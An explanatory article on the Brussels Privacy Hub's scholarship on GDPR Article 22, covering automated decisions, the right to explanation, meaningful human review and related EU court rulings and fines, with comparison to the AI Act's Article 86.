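# The Brussels Privacy Hub on automated decisions, the GDPR and the right to explanation

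## The Hub and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions

The Brussels Privacy Hub is a research centre for data protection and privacy law at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB). Since 2017, scholars connected with it have written about automated decisions, which computer systems make about people without human involvement, such as refusing a loan or rejecting a job application. They examine what the law owes people subject to these decisions. Most of this work concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which was adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018. Later work also covers the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adopted in 2024.

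A woman who applies online for a loan may be refused within seconds, without any employee looking at her application. The bank's scoring system rates her on her income, payment history and other data, and rejects her if her score falls below the bank's threshold. She may want to know whether a machine made the decision, why it refused her, and whether a person at the bank will review the decision and perhaps change it. EU law's general rules on these questions are in the GDPR, which covers them in separate articles and is much clearer about some than others.

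### What Article 22 gives the applicant

Under the GDPR, the applicant is the data subject, and the bank is the controller because it decides why and how to process her data. Article 22(1) gives her a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The rule extends to profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, which includes credit scoring. Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision with significant effects.

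The word "solely" considerably narrows Article 22(1). Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, point out that the rule does not cover profiling that merely supports a human decision-maker. If a loan officer reads the score, weighs it against the rest of the file and then refuses the loan, the rule does not apply. The case is harder when the officer simply confirms whatever the system produces, and Article 22 contains no test for it.

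Lawyers have also disagreed about whether Article 22(1) is a general ban or a right to object. Under a ban, a bank that automates refusals without a valid exception breaks the law whether or not anyone complains, whereas a right to object would let the bank go ahead until the applicant objects. In practice, the ban reading has prevailed. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that advised on EU law until 2018, adopted it. Lazcoz and de Hert report that district courts in The Hague and Amsterdam did too, although the legal scholar Luca Tosoni defended the right-to-object reading in 2021. Ireland's Data Protection Commission now tells the public, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, that such processing is lawful only where an exception applies.

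Article 22(2) contains the exceptions. A controller may automate the decision fully if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the data subject;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards; or
- the data subject has given explicit consent.

A bank would most likely invoke the contract exception. But one can argue that full automation is hardly ever *necessary* for a loan, since banks lent money for centuries without it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that controllers such as banks could rely on this exception even where a person could have made the decision. The exceptions are wide even without that change, and the legal scholar Maja Brkan has compared the article to Swiss cheese.

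Where the bank relies on the contract or on consent, Article 22(3) obliges it to provide safeguards, including "at least" the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. The applicant can use these only after the decision and must request them, and contesting a refusal does not entitle her to the loan. Regulators can enforce the bank's duty to provide them. In June 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined Foodinho, a food delivery platform, €2.6 million over discriminatory algorithms that managed its riders. It found, among other violations, that Foodinho had not provided the Article 22(3) safeguards, which were required because its automated decisions rested on contractual necessity.

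The applicant's position is less certain when a statute authorises the automation. Article 22(3) does not cover that case, and the GDPR leaves the "suitable measures" to the authorising law without listing any. Member states differ in the safeguards they require and in how much automation they allow.

Article 22(4) also limits the use of sensitive data, such as data on health, sexual orientation or ethnic origin. A fully automated decision may use such data only if the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest, and suitable safeguards must be in place either way. So a bank that can justify an automated decision by the loan contract still cannot use the applicant's medical history in the score on the basis of that contract alone.

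### The missing explanation

None of this explains to the applicant why the system refused her. The GDPR, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), sets out its information duties in Articles 13 to 15. Article 13 applies when the bank collects data from her, Article 14 when it obtains her data from another source, such as a credit reference agency, and Article 15 when she asks for access to her data. For automated decisions under Article 22, all three require the controller to disclose that it uses such decision-making and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing for her.

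A bank normally owes the notices under Articles 13 and 14 around the time it obtains the data, before it has decided anything, so they can hardly describe more than the system in general. The applicant can make an Article 15 request after the refusal, when there is a particular decision to ask about. Yet all three articles use the same wording. "The logic involved" could mean how the system generally weighs income against missed payments, or which of those factors led to a particular refusal.

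Legislators are now reconsidering parts of these duties. The Commission proposed changes in 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU digital laws. According to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026), the proposal would let controllers refuse or charge for access requests that they judge abusive, and would lighten the Article 13 duties where the relationship between the parties is clear. The member states' governments agreed their own position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Brussels Times's *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that they back simpler handling of "unfounded or excessive" requests and some relief from information duties in "low risk" situations. An automatic credit refusal is hard to call low risk. Stricter rules on access requests could affect the applicant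 more, since she relies on Article 15 to get information after the decision. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has a position, so the 2016 text still applies for now.

The GDPR mentions an explanation of the individual decision only in Recital 71. The recital, as reproduced by DSGVO-Portal, an online edition of the GDPR, lists safeguards that should accompany automated decisions. They include human intervention, the chance to state one's view and the chance to challenge the decision, all of which are also in Article 22(3). The recital adds specific information for the data subject and a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment", neither of which is in the article. The recital is also broader because its list applies "in any case", after a sentence that covers decisions authorised by law as well as those based on contract or consent.

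A recital guides the interpretation of an EU law but creates no right by itself. This led to the dispute over a right to explanation, meaning a person's right to be told why a particular automated decision about them came out as it did. One side can point out that the legislators put the explanation in the preamble and left it out of the binding article. The other can reply that the words "at least" in Article 22(3) make its list a minimum, and that Articles 13 to 15 already require "meaningful" information. Malgieri and Comandé's 2017 paper on "legibility", one of the best-known works by a Hub author, supports the second view.

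The rule dates back to the GDPR's predecessor, the 1995 Data Protection Directive. Article 15 of the directive required member states to protect people from significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of personal aspects such as their creditworthiness. The American privacy scholar Daniel Solove has cited the provision as a sign that European regulators recognised early a danger that US law neglected. He compared the danger to Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, in which Joseph K. faces an authority that will not reason with him.

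In practice the provision achieved little. Lazcoz and de Hert describe it as rarely enforced, poorly understood and easily circumvented, and repeat earlier commentators' verdict that it was a "second-class" data protection right. In 2022 they feared that Article 22 would turn out the same way. That fear now looks too pessimistic, because the EU's Court of Justice has since ruled on credit scoring under both Article 22 and the access right in Article 15 of the GDPR. But for more than two decades there was very little case law on what the rule required, so academic interpretation could have unusual influence.

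### The Hub and its authors

Christopher Kuner and Paul De Hert, both law professors at VUB, founded the Brussels Privacy Hub in 2014. Its archived website describes it as a platform for research on all aspects of privacy and data protection, mainly legal but with contributions from fields such as computer security and economics. Most of its members work for the university and belong to a larger research group there, Law, Science, Technology and Society (LSTS).

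The Brussels Privacy Hub also gets money from research projects, training courses and private donors. Google was the largest private donor when the Hub last updated its archived funding page. The Hub says there that it accepts donations only as unrestricted gifts and refuses grants that would limit its research. Google's funding may matter to readers because the company has much at stake in the GDPR, but the positions that the Hub's authors take on automated decisions would, if anything, make things harder for large users of algorithms.

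The Brussels Privacy Hub set up its working paper series, edited by de Hert and Kuner, to circulate research in progress for comment. Automated decisions are a small part of the series. The archived site lists twelve papers, numbered between 19 and 32, on subjects that include Chinese cybersecurity reviews, pandemic policing, facial recognition in the United States and anonymous mobile phone use. Judging by the titles, only No. 32, by Lazcoz and de Hert, is about automated decisions. A 2020 paper on the turn to ethics in data protection law is close to the subject because it uses artificial intelligence as its case. The series still runs. CDSL (2026), a cybersecurity research group at the same university, lists the series' two 2025 papers in its annual review, and both concern EU data governance policy.

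The better-known writings appeared in academic journals instead. The legibility paper came out in *International Data Privacy Law*, a journal that Kuner founded and edited. A 2024 article by Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, which proposes licensing for high-risk AI, appeared in *Computer Law and Security Review*, where two people with posts at the Hub now hold senior editorial positions. Such overlaps are common in this small field, but they make publication in these journals weak evidence of what people outside the Hub's circle thought of the work.

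An affiliate here is someone who has held a post at the Hub or done research at VUB in the group that houses it. De Hert has done both. Gianclaudio Malgieri was a doctoral student at VUB when the legibility paper appeared in 2017. His first recorded post at the Hub was training coordinator, from 2018 to 2020, according to LSTS's *Gianclaudio Malgieri*, and he had become co-director by about 2022. He is now an associate professor at Leiden University, and CPDP's *Gianclaudio Malgieri*, a speaker's page for a large annual privacy conference in Brussels, lists him as Honorary Director of the Hub. Kuner was director until 2023, according to The Org's *Christopher Kuner*. Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon, a professor of IT law, is now co-director, according to LSTS's *Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon*.

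The other authors are connected to the Hub through De Hert and Malgieri. Guillermo Lazcoz wrote with De Hert. Giovanni Comandé, a law professor in Pisa, and the American law professors Margot Kaminski and Frank Pasquale, all from outside the Hub, wrote with Malgieri. Calling the legibility paper "the Hub's position" is convenient shorthand at best, because one of its authors never belonged to the Hub and the other was then a doctoral student in a neighbouring research group.

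The Hub has no doctrine either, and its authors disagree about transparency in particular. Malgieri and Comandé centre their reading of the GDPR on the affected person's understanding. Lazcoz and de Hert complain that legal analysis has focused mostly on transparency at the expense of everything else in Article 22, and they want more attention to human intervention and the controller's accountability for it. The two views can coexist, since a bank could owe its applicant both a clear account of the decision and a competent reviewer. But they lead to different priorities for a regulator with limited time.

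### Evidence of influence

Whether these authors changed the law is a separate question from whether they read it correctly. The evidence on their influence comes in three grades.

A citation in an official document, such as a judgment, a regulator's guidelines or a Commission paper, is the strongest evidence of influence. It proves that officials knew the work, though they may have cited it for a minor point or after making up their minds. Readers need to check the document itself to see what the citation was for. Malgieri's CPDP profile, for instance, mentions citations by the Commission, the Council of Europe and an Advocate General of the Court of Justice, but it doesn't identify the documents, so readers can't check them.

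A recorded intervention before legislators settled a text, such as Malgieri's part in a 2023 appeal to the negotiators of the AI Act, is weaker evidence of influence. It shows that the people involved asked for something while it was still possible to get it, but many other groups lobby on any large EU law, and several may have asked for the same thing.

Resemblance alone is the weakest evidence that scholarship influenced a law, because the scholars may have drawn on the law instead. Lazcoz and de Hert observe that their approach to human intervention fits the governance model of the proposed AI Act. The Commission published that proposal in April 2021, and the Hub dates their paper to January 2022. The scholars had read the draft law before they wrote.

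## Whether the GDPR gives a right to an explanation

Scholars began to disagree about the right to explanation almost as soon as legislators adopted the GDPR. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) wrote that the regulation would in effect let people ask why an algorithm had made a decision about them. They relied on the information duties in Articles 13 to 15 and the safeguards in Article 22. Government bodies and journalists made the same claim.

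### The case against the right

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist*, replied that the claim conflated several things. They distinguished two kinds of explanation. An explanation of *system functionality* covers how a system works in general, such as the types of data it uses and the structure of its decision tree. An explanation of a *specific decision* covers why the system reached a particular result about a person, including how much weight it gave each piece of her data.

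Before a decision, a controller can explain only how the system works, because there is no result to account for yet. Once a bank has refused an applicant, it can tell her that two missed payments outweighed her salary. Wachter and her co-authors allowed one exception, for a simple model that the bank discloses fully, because the applicant could then work out her own result beforehand.

They then looked for the right in three places, starting with Article 22(3). That article leaves the explanation to the non-binding recital, and they took the drafting history as a sign that legislators had intended this. In 2013 the European Parliament proposed putting a right to an explanation in the binding article. In 2014 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, preferred a recital, and the final text followed the Council. They also argued, on grounds of legal certainty, that regulators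 cannot fairly fine a company for breaching a duty that no one has clearly laid down.

Wachter and her co-authors ruled out Articles 13 and 14 because those notices come before any decision. Article 15 was harder to rule out because people can also use it after a decision. They relied mainly on its wording. It uses the phrase "envisaged consequences", which refers to the future, and repeats the language of Articles 13 and 14, whereas Recital 71 refers to "the decision reached". They also pointed to practice under the 1995 directive, where national laws had mostly limited the access right to general information. German law went further and gave people a separate right to learn the main reasons for an unfavourable automated decision. If access to the "logical structure" of the processing had already covered those reasons, they argued, German legislators would not have needed the extra right.

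Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded that the GDPR contains only a limited "right to be informed" about how an automated decision-making system works. They were interpreting the law as it stood in 2017, and they accepted that courts might later find a right to explanation in the "suitable measures" that Article 22(3) requires.

The drafting history is their best evidence on Article 22, but it doesn't settle much about Article 15. Parliament's failed amendment concerned the safeguards for automated decisions, so its defeat shows that legislators refused to list an explanation among them. It leaves open what they meant by "meaningful information" in Article 15.

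### Legibility

Malgieri and Comandé (2017) replied in the same journal later that year with *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*. They started from the premise that people affected by algorithms often do not know about them and could not understand them anyway. Ordinary transparency addresses only the first problem. A bank that published its source code would be transparent, but most of its applicants would not understand the code. Legibility requires the information to be both available and comprehensible to the person concerned.

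Their legal argument depends on reading the GDPR's provisions together. Article 22(3) lets the applicant contest a refusal, which is hard to do without knowing what caused it. The "meaningful information" that Article 15 requires must therefore be enough for her to use her rights under Article 22(3), and Recital 71 confirms that this includes an explanation of the decision. On this reading, the recital only helps to interpret a binding article, which avoids the objection that a recital cannot create rights.

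Malgieri and Comandé wanted the information to cover an algorithm's "architecture" and its "implementation", roughly how it is built and how the controller uses it in practice. They recommended that controllers carry out a "legibility test" to check whether what they tell people meets this standard. They also read Article 22 broadly, so that a decision could count as solely automated even if a human was involved only nominally, and "significant effects" could include price discrimination and manipulative marketing. The broad reading matters because the right to an explanation applies only to decisions that Article 22 covers.

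They accepted that a company's interest in protecting trade secrets might limit what it has to disclose. But they found that the law generally favours data protection rights, so secrecy should restrict disclosure only slightly.

They raised an obvious difficulty with their own proposal, which is that some machine-learning systems may be unintelligible even to the companies that use them. A controller cannot explain a system that it does not understand, so the law must either accept a simplified account in such cases or discourage companies from using such systems.

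Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, similarly argued that Articles 13 to 15 already provide a right to explanation, "whether one uses the phrase or not". They would interpret this right functionally and flexibly, so that a person receives at least enough information to exercise her rights under the GDPR and human rights law. Their standard is looser than Malgieri and Comandé's because it requires the information to serve that purpose but does not prescribe a test for controllers to run.

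### What national legislators did

Malgieri's *Automated decision-making in the EU Member States* (2019) surveyed the national laws that implemented the GDPR and found nine with specific rules on automated decisions. Two of these countries, France and Hungary, guaranteed an explanation. The French right, which dates from a 2016 statute, covers decisions by public authorities but not by private companies such as banks. Edwards and Veale, in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), still saw important advantages in it over the GDPR. It obliges the authority to disclose how far and in what way the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it processed and where they came from. In June 2018 France's Constitutional Council ruled that authorities could not avoid this duty by claiming trade secrecy or intellectual property, according to *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making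 Systems* (2022). These national laws are weak evidence against Malgieri and Comandé's view. Countries might not be expected to legislate for a right that the GDPR already gave, as Wachter and her co-authors had argued from the German law, but the GDPR itself tells member states to lay down safeguards when they authorise automated decisions by law.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice settled much of the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. It refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

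CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy. It had told CK little except that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had already given her enough information, so CK sued again.

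The information she had received was also odd, because it showed that she had a very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had led to the refusal.

The Viennese court that heard her second case appointed an expert to say what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included:

- the personal data that went into each factor;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the agency had given CK for each factor; and
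- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, to check the agency's account. The Viennese court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives a person "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The controller must describe, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, so that she can understand which of her data it used. The Court reasoned mainly that people cannot properly state their view or contest a decision under Article 22(3) without understanding the reasons for it. In CK's case, the agency also had to explain why the actual assessment differed from the favourable one it had shown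 her.

Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets the standard, because an ordinary person could not follow them. The controller therefore need not hand over its algorithm, but it cannot use the system's complexity as an excuse for giving no explanation.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The agency might say, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. Wachter and Mittelstadt had promoted this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, with Chris Russell in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They thought companies should offer counterfactuals even though, in their view, the GDPR did not require it. Counterfactuals are easy to understand and reveal little of the model, but they can mislead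 by omission, because there may be many and the company chooses which to mention.

The Court also held that if a controller believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule.

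CK's case also shows how long it can take to enforce the right. More than five years passed between the final Austrian ruling in her favour and the EU Court of Justice's judgment, and the Viennese court still had to decide exactly what the agency must tell her.

### How the 2017 readings fared

The Court's ruling contradicted the main claim of Wachter and her co-authors. The Court found a right to an explanation in Article 15, the provision they had discussed at greatest length before concluding that it covered only the system in general. The ruling was consistent with several of their narrower claims. The Court used Recital 71 to interpret a binding article and did not treat it as a source of rights. It agreed that controllers need not disclose the algorithm, and the right it recognised covers only decisions that fall under Article 22.

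Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, writes that the judgment "arguably confirmed" a right to explanation. Given the Court's words, this caution seems unnecessary about whether the right exists. It is reasonable about what the right contains, because the Court requires an account of the "procedure and principles" but does not say whether this includes the weight of each factor.

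Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), whose role was to propose an answer to the judges before they ruled, thought the controller should describe the criteria and their weighting. He also thought the information should be complete enough for the person to check that the stated method really led to the result. The Court's formal answer includes neither requirement. CK had good reason to want the second requirement, because the first explanation CK received did not match the facts.

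The Court's reading largely matched Malgieri and Comandé's central argument. Like them, it read Article 15 in the light of Article 22(3) and Recital 71, and it insisted that the person must be able to understand the information. It did not adopt the word "legibility" or their test for controllers, and it was more neutral than they were on trade secrets. The Advocate General noted a passage in the EU's Trade Secrets Directive under which the directive should not affect people's right of access to their data, but he still favoured balancing that right against trade secrets case by case, and the Court agreed.

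The judgment cites no scholars, as is usual for the Court of Justice. The Advocate General's Opinion cites the legibility paper in two footnotes, one supporting the remark that people often cannot understand algorithms and the other about the word "meaningful", which different language versions of the GDPR render as something closer to "comprehensible" or to "significant". The Advocate General concluded that the two senses complement each other, and the Court adopted this conclusion, citing his Opinion. The paper's documented influence on the case is therefore limited to a fairly small linguistic point. When the Advocate General stated that a right to explanation exists, he cited other authors, and for the functional reading of Article 15 he cited Selbst and Powles. His list of notable writings on the question includes Wachter and her co-authors, as well as a 2021 article by Kaminski and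 Malgieri.

### The AI Act's own right to explanation

The AI Act deals with explanations at two levels. Article 13 covers the information that the provider, which develops a high-risk AI system, must give the deployer, which uses it. Providers must design these systems so that deployers can interpret the output, and must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations. This helps a bank that buys a scoring system, for example, but Article 13 doesn't directly entitle the bank's loan applicants to any information.

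Article 86 gives the affected person a right of her own. It resembles the GDPR right but differs from it in several respects:

| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any automated processing of personal data | High-risk AI systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, except critical infrastructure |
| Human involvement | The decision must be solely automated | A person may take the decision on the basis of the system's output |
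| Effects required | Legal or similarly significant | The same, and the person must consider them harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Who owes the explanation | The controller | The deployer that took the decision |
| What it must cover | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

The most important difference is how the two laws treat human involvement. If a loan officer reads an AI-generated score and then refuses the loan, the applicant may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR but can have one under Article 86 of the AI Act, which lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The GDPR is broader in that it also applies to simple scoring formulas that would not count as AI.

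The two rights can also apply against different companies. CK obtained her ruling against the credit agency, which had produced the score. Under Article 86 she would normally ask the phone operator for an explanation, because it refused the contract. The operator may know only that the score was too low. How well it can explain the refusal then depends on what the system's provider has told it under Article 13.

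Article 86(3) further limits the new right, which applies only "to the extent that" EU law does not provide the same right elsewhere. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the GDPR does provide it for fully automated decisions about people, so Article 86 matters mainly for decisions in which a human took part. If courts strengthen the GDPR right, Article 86 will add less. The boundary is arguable, because the two explanations differ in content and a deployer might owe parts of both. Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, see innovative potential in Article 86 but also structural weaknesses.

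The AI Act adds no right to contest a decision. Article 85 allows anyone to complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act, but the authority oversees the AI system and need not reopen an individual refusal. The applicant whose loan officer relied on an AI score may learn the main reasons for the refusal and still have no right under the GDPR or the AI Act to make the bank reconsider. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive partly addresses this for consumer loans by letting borrowers request an explanation and a review whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing. It gives job applicants no equivalent right. This is a weakness if, as Malgieri and Comandé argued and the Court accepted, explanations are mainly meant to let people challenge decisions.

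The European Parliament added the right to explanation in Article 86 as part of its negotiating position of June 2023. Neither the Commission's proposal of April 2021 nor the Council's position of December 2022 contained it. Parliament had tried to write such a right into the GDPR ten years earlier, but this time the right was kept in the final text. That text is less detailed than Parliament's version, which would have covered the main parameters of the decision and the related input data. The final text refers only to the decision's "main elements".

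Several groups had reason to want such a right, and BEUC, the umbrella body for European consumer organisations, also claims credit for it. Kaminski and Malgieri's chapter on Article 86 cannot have shaped the text, because it appeared in 2026, two years after the Act was adopted. The right clearly resembles what Malgieri had defended since 2017, but Parliament had been asking for a right to explanation since 2013, before the legibility paper.

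## Whether human intervention protects people

An explanation is of limited use to a loan applicant unless someone at the bank can change the decision. Lazcoz and de Hert thought the debate about transparency had neglected that person. In the abstract of their working paper, they call Article 22 an "unenforceable second-class right". They still defend human intervention, provided the law treats it mainly as part of the controller's responsibility for its own decisions.

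### Review before the decision and review on request

Under Article 22, a controller that cannot use one of the exceptions must involve a person before a system's decision takes effect, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. A controller that can use an exception may let the system decide alone, but Article 22(3) requires it to provide a human reviewer afterwards if the data subject asks for one. Lazcoz and de Hert call this a human out of the loop.

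They illustrate the difference with examples from the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on artificial intelligence, which preceded the AI Act. The Commission suggested that only a person should be able to reject an application for social security benefits, but that a system could reject a credit card application as long as a person could review the rejection later. The benefit claimant gets a human decision without having to ask, whereas the credit card applicant has to know that she can ask for a review, and she goes without the card while she waits.

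Review before the decision can also remove protections, because a loan officer's meaningful involvement takes the refusal outside Article 22 and frees the bank from the duties that come with it. Whether those duties apply therefore depends on how much the officer actually does. The GDPR does not entitle the applicant to know that an officer was involved. Lazcoz and de Hert think the information duties should apply whether or not a person took part.

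### What the reviewer is for

Lazcoz and de Hert went back to the Commission's preparatory papers for the 1995 directive to find out what legislators wanted human intervention to achieve. In 1990 the Commission feared that powerful institutions would judge people solely on their "data shadow" and leave them no influence over the result. In 1992 it also worried that sophisticated software can look objective and beyond dispute, and that decision-makers might give it so much weight that they abdicate their own responsibilities.

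Lazcoz and de Hert conclude from these papers that human intervention is meant to let people contest decisions and to keep controllers answerable for them.

The Brussels Privacy Hub regards contesting as the weaker basis, because it relies on individuals to find and challenge bad decisions. It cites two problems raised by Reuben Binns, who studies human judgment in algorithmic systems. People have unequal resources for challenging decisions. Challenges also expose only the errors that harm the applicant, since someone who gets a loan by mistake has no reason to complain.

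Article 5(2) GDPR makes the controller responsible for complying with the regulation's principles, including fairness and accuracy, and requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance even if no one complains. On this view, a bank's reviewers do meaningful work if the bank can show that they help make its decisions lawful, fair and accurate.

Lazcoz and de Hert propose recording that evidence in the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which Article 35 GDPR requires before high-risk processing. Article 35 does not contain the word "solely", so it covers decisions by an officer who consults a score as well as automatic refusals. The bank would state in the DPIA who intervenes, at what stage and with what authority, and would keep the assessment up to date.

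Lazcoz and de Hert also have a practical reason for preferring to assess the whole system. If an officer agrees with the score in a single file, nobody can tell whether she considered the case or always agrees. A bank that compares thousands of files has a better chance of finding out. The legal scholar Guido Noto La Diega had argued that one can judge only case by case whether intervention is meaningful, and Lazcoz and de Hert say that their view is "quite the opposite".

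They are probably right about how to detect a careless reviewer. But their approach is less useful to an applicant who wants to know whether anyone considered *her* file. A bank's reviewers may be attentive on average and still have missed her case, and the GDPR does not require the bank to publish its data protection impact assessment or show it to her.

### Rubber-stamping

The main objection to human review is automation bias, the tendency of people to defer to machines. A reviewer with a long queue and no means of questioning a score will usually approve it. Giovanni Sartor and Francesca Lagioia, whom Lazcoz and de Hert cite, add that staff are unlikely to review a decision properly when the review costs more than the decision seems to be worth. Even a diligent reviewer may struggle because, as Maja Brkan has pointed out, a person can hardly justify departing from an output that depends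 on complex relations across large datasets. A reviewer who approves everything may even do harm by making automated decisions look supervised.

Lazcoz and de Hert concede most of this, but reply that "human intervention will not work without human governance", meaning that the organisation has to choose, equip and check its reviewers. They cite research in which well-designed combinations of people and machines reduced discrimination or improved performance. They also draw on Binns's division of labour, in which the algorithm finds patterns across many cases and the reviewer considers the circumstances of each case.

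The Brussels Privacy Hub's argument implies that a bank must try a different arrangement if its data protection impact assessment shows that its officers routinely apply the system's output, or that their involvement makes the decisions no fairer or more accurate. If no arrangement works, the decisions legally count as solely automated and are illegal unless an exception applies.

Lazcoz and de Hert acknowledge that data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) are mainly self-assessments, although regulators can check them. That is the weak point, because a bank has an obvious reason not to find its reviewers useless if it would then have to stop using its system. The working paper gives no example of a controller whose DPIA found that reviewers were simply approving the system's decisions. Lazcoz and de Hert describe their approach as "trial-and-error" and accept that the law should look for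 better remedies if meaningful intervention proves impossible.

### How much involvement is enough

The GDPR does not define "solely" in Article 22. Wachter and her co-authors feared in 2017 that a nominal human role would be enough to escape the article, citing a 2014 judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice about the credit agency SCHUFA. The Article 29 Working Party took a stricter view in its 2018 guidelines, which its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed. Under the guidelines, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, including anything the data subject adds when she has requested the review.

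Courts that apply this standard can still disagree about the facts. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court adopted the test of "meaningful human intervention" in cases drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. It accepted that Uber's staff had taken part in decisions to remove several drivers for alleged fraud. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion because Uber had not shown that its employees' role was much more than symbolic.

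The Dutch data protection authority has since tried to make the standard more precise. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, its draft guidance of March 2025 requires reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the system and to use that authority when warranted. Without the second condition, a reviewer who had the authority but never used it could meet the standard.

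The Court of Justice took a different approach to the problem in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA gave only a general description, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

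The Court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also feared a gap in protection if only the lender's step counted as the decision. SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how the score worked.

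After *SCHUFA*, Article 22 can still apply when a loan officer makes the final decision. The officer's involvement may mean that the lender's refusal is not itself an automated decision, but the agency's score can still be one if the lender relies on it heavily enough. The Court did not specify how much reliance is enough. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score clearly relies on the score enough, while one that refuses half of them might not. The answer depends on how the bank treats many applicants, which fits Lazcoz and de Hert's preference for assessing the whole system.

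Davis and Schwemer argue in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* that the word "decision" should also include recommendations that lead to a particular outcome for a person. In its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the EDPB accepts that an online platform's choice of what to show a user might be a decision under Article 22, particularly where it can have serious consequences for her.

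### Enforcement since 2022

Lazcoz and de Hert were already overstating the problem when they called Article 22 unenforceable. They cite the Italian fine against Foodinho and the Amsterdam cases in their footnotes, and they write in the body of the paper, which is more hopeful than the abstract, that the law's human intervention requirement "can be enforced". They still had good reason to call Article 22 a second-class right. In 2020 the District Court in The Hague ruled on SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting benefit and tax fraud, on human rights grounds and considered it unnecessary to decide whether the system fell under Article 22.

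In *SCHUFA*, the Court gave Article 22 much more force by widening the meaning of a decision and adopting the reading of Article 22(1) as a ban. It relied on that ruling when it dealt with the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

The largest penalty came in August 2026, when the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked with the Dutch on the case, Uber had suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently closed them for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. They affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn money on the platform.

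The fine is the second-largest under the GDPR, behind Ireland's €1.2 billion fine against Meta, and Uber has said it will appeal, according to Sterling's Reuters report *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026) quotes Uber as saying that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute decisions. The timing of those reviews could matter on appeal, because a review that begins only after Uber has blocked an account may satisfy Article 22(3) but comes too late to make the original block a human decision.

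The case has taken six years to get this far. It began in 2020 with a complaint by the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Courts also do not always uphold large fines, and PPC Land notes that a Luxembourg court sent a €746 million fine against Amazon back to the regulator. Because the Dutch authority found no human involvement at all, the Uber decision does little to settle how much involvement by a reviewer is enough.

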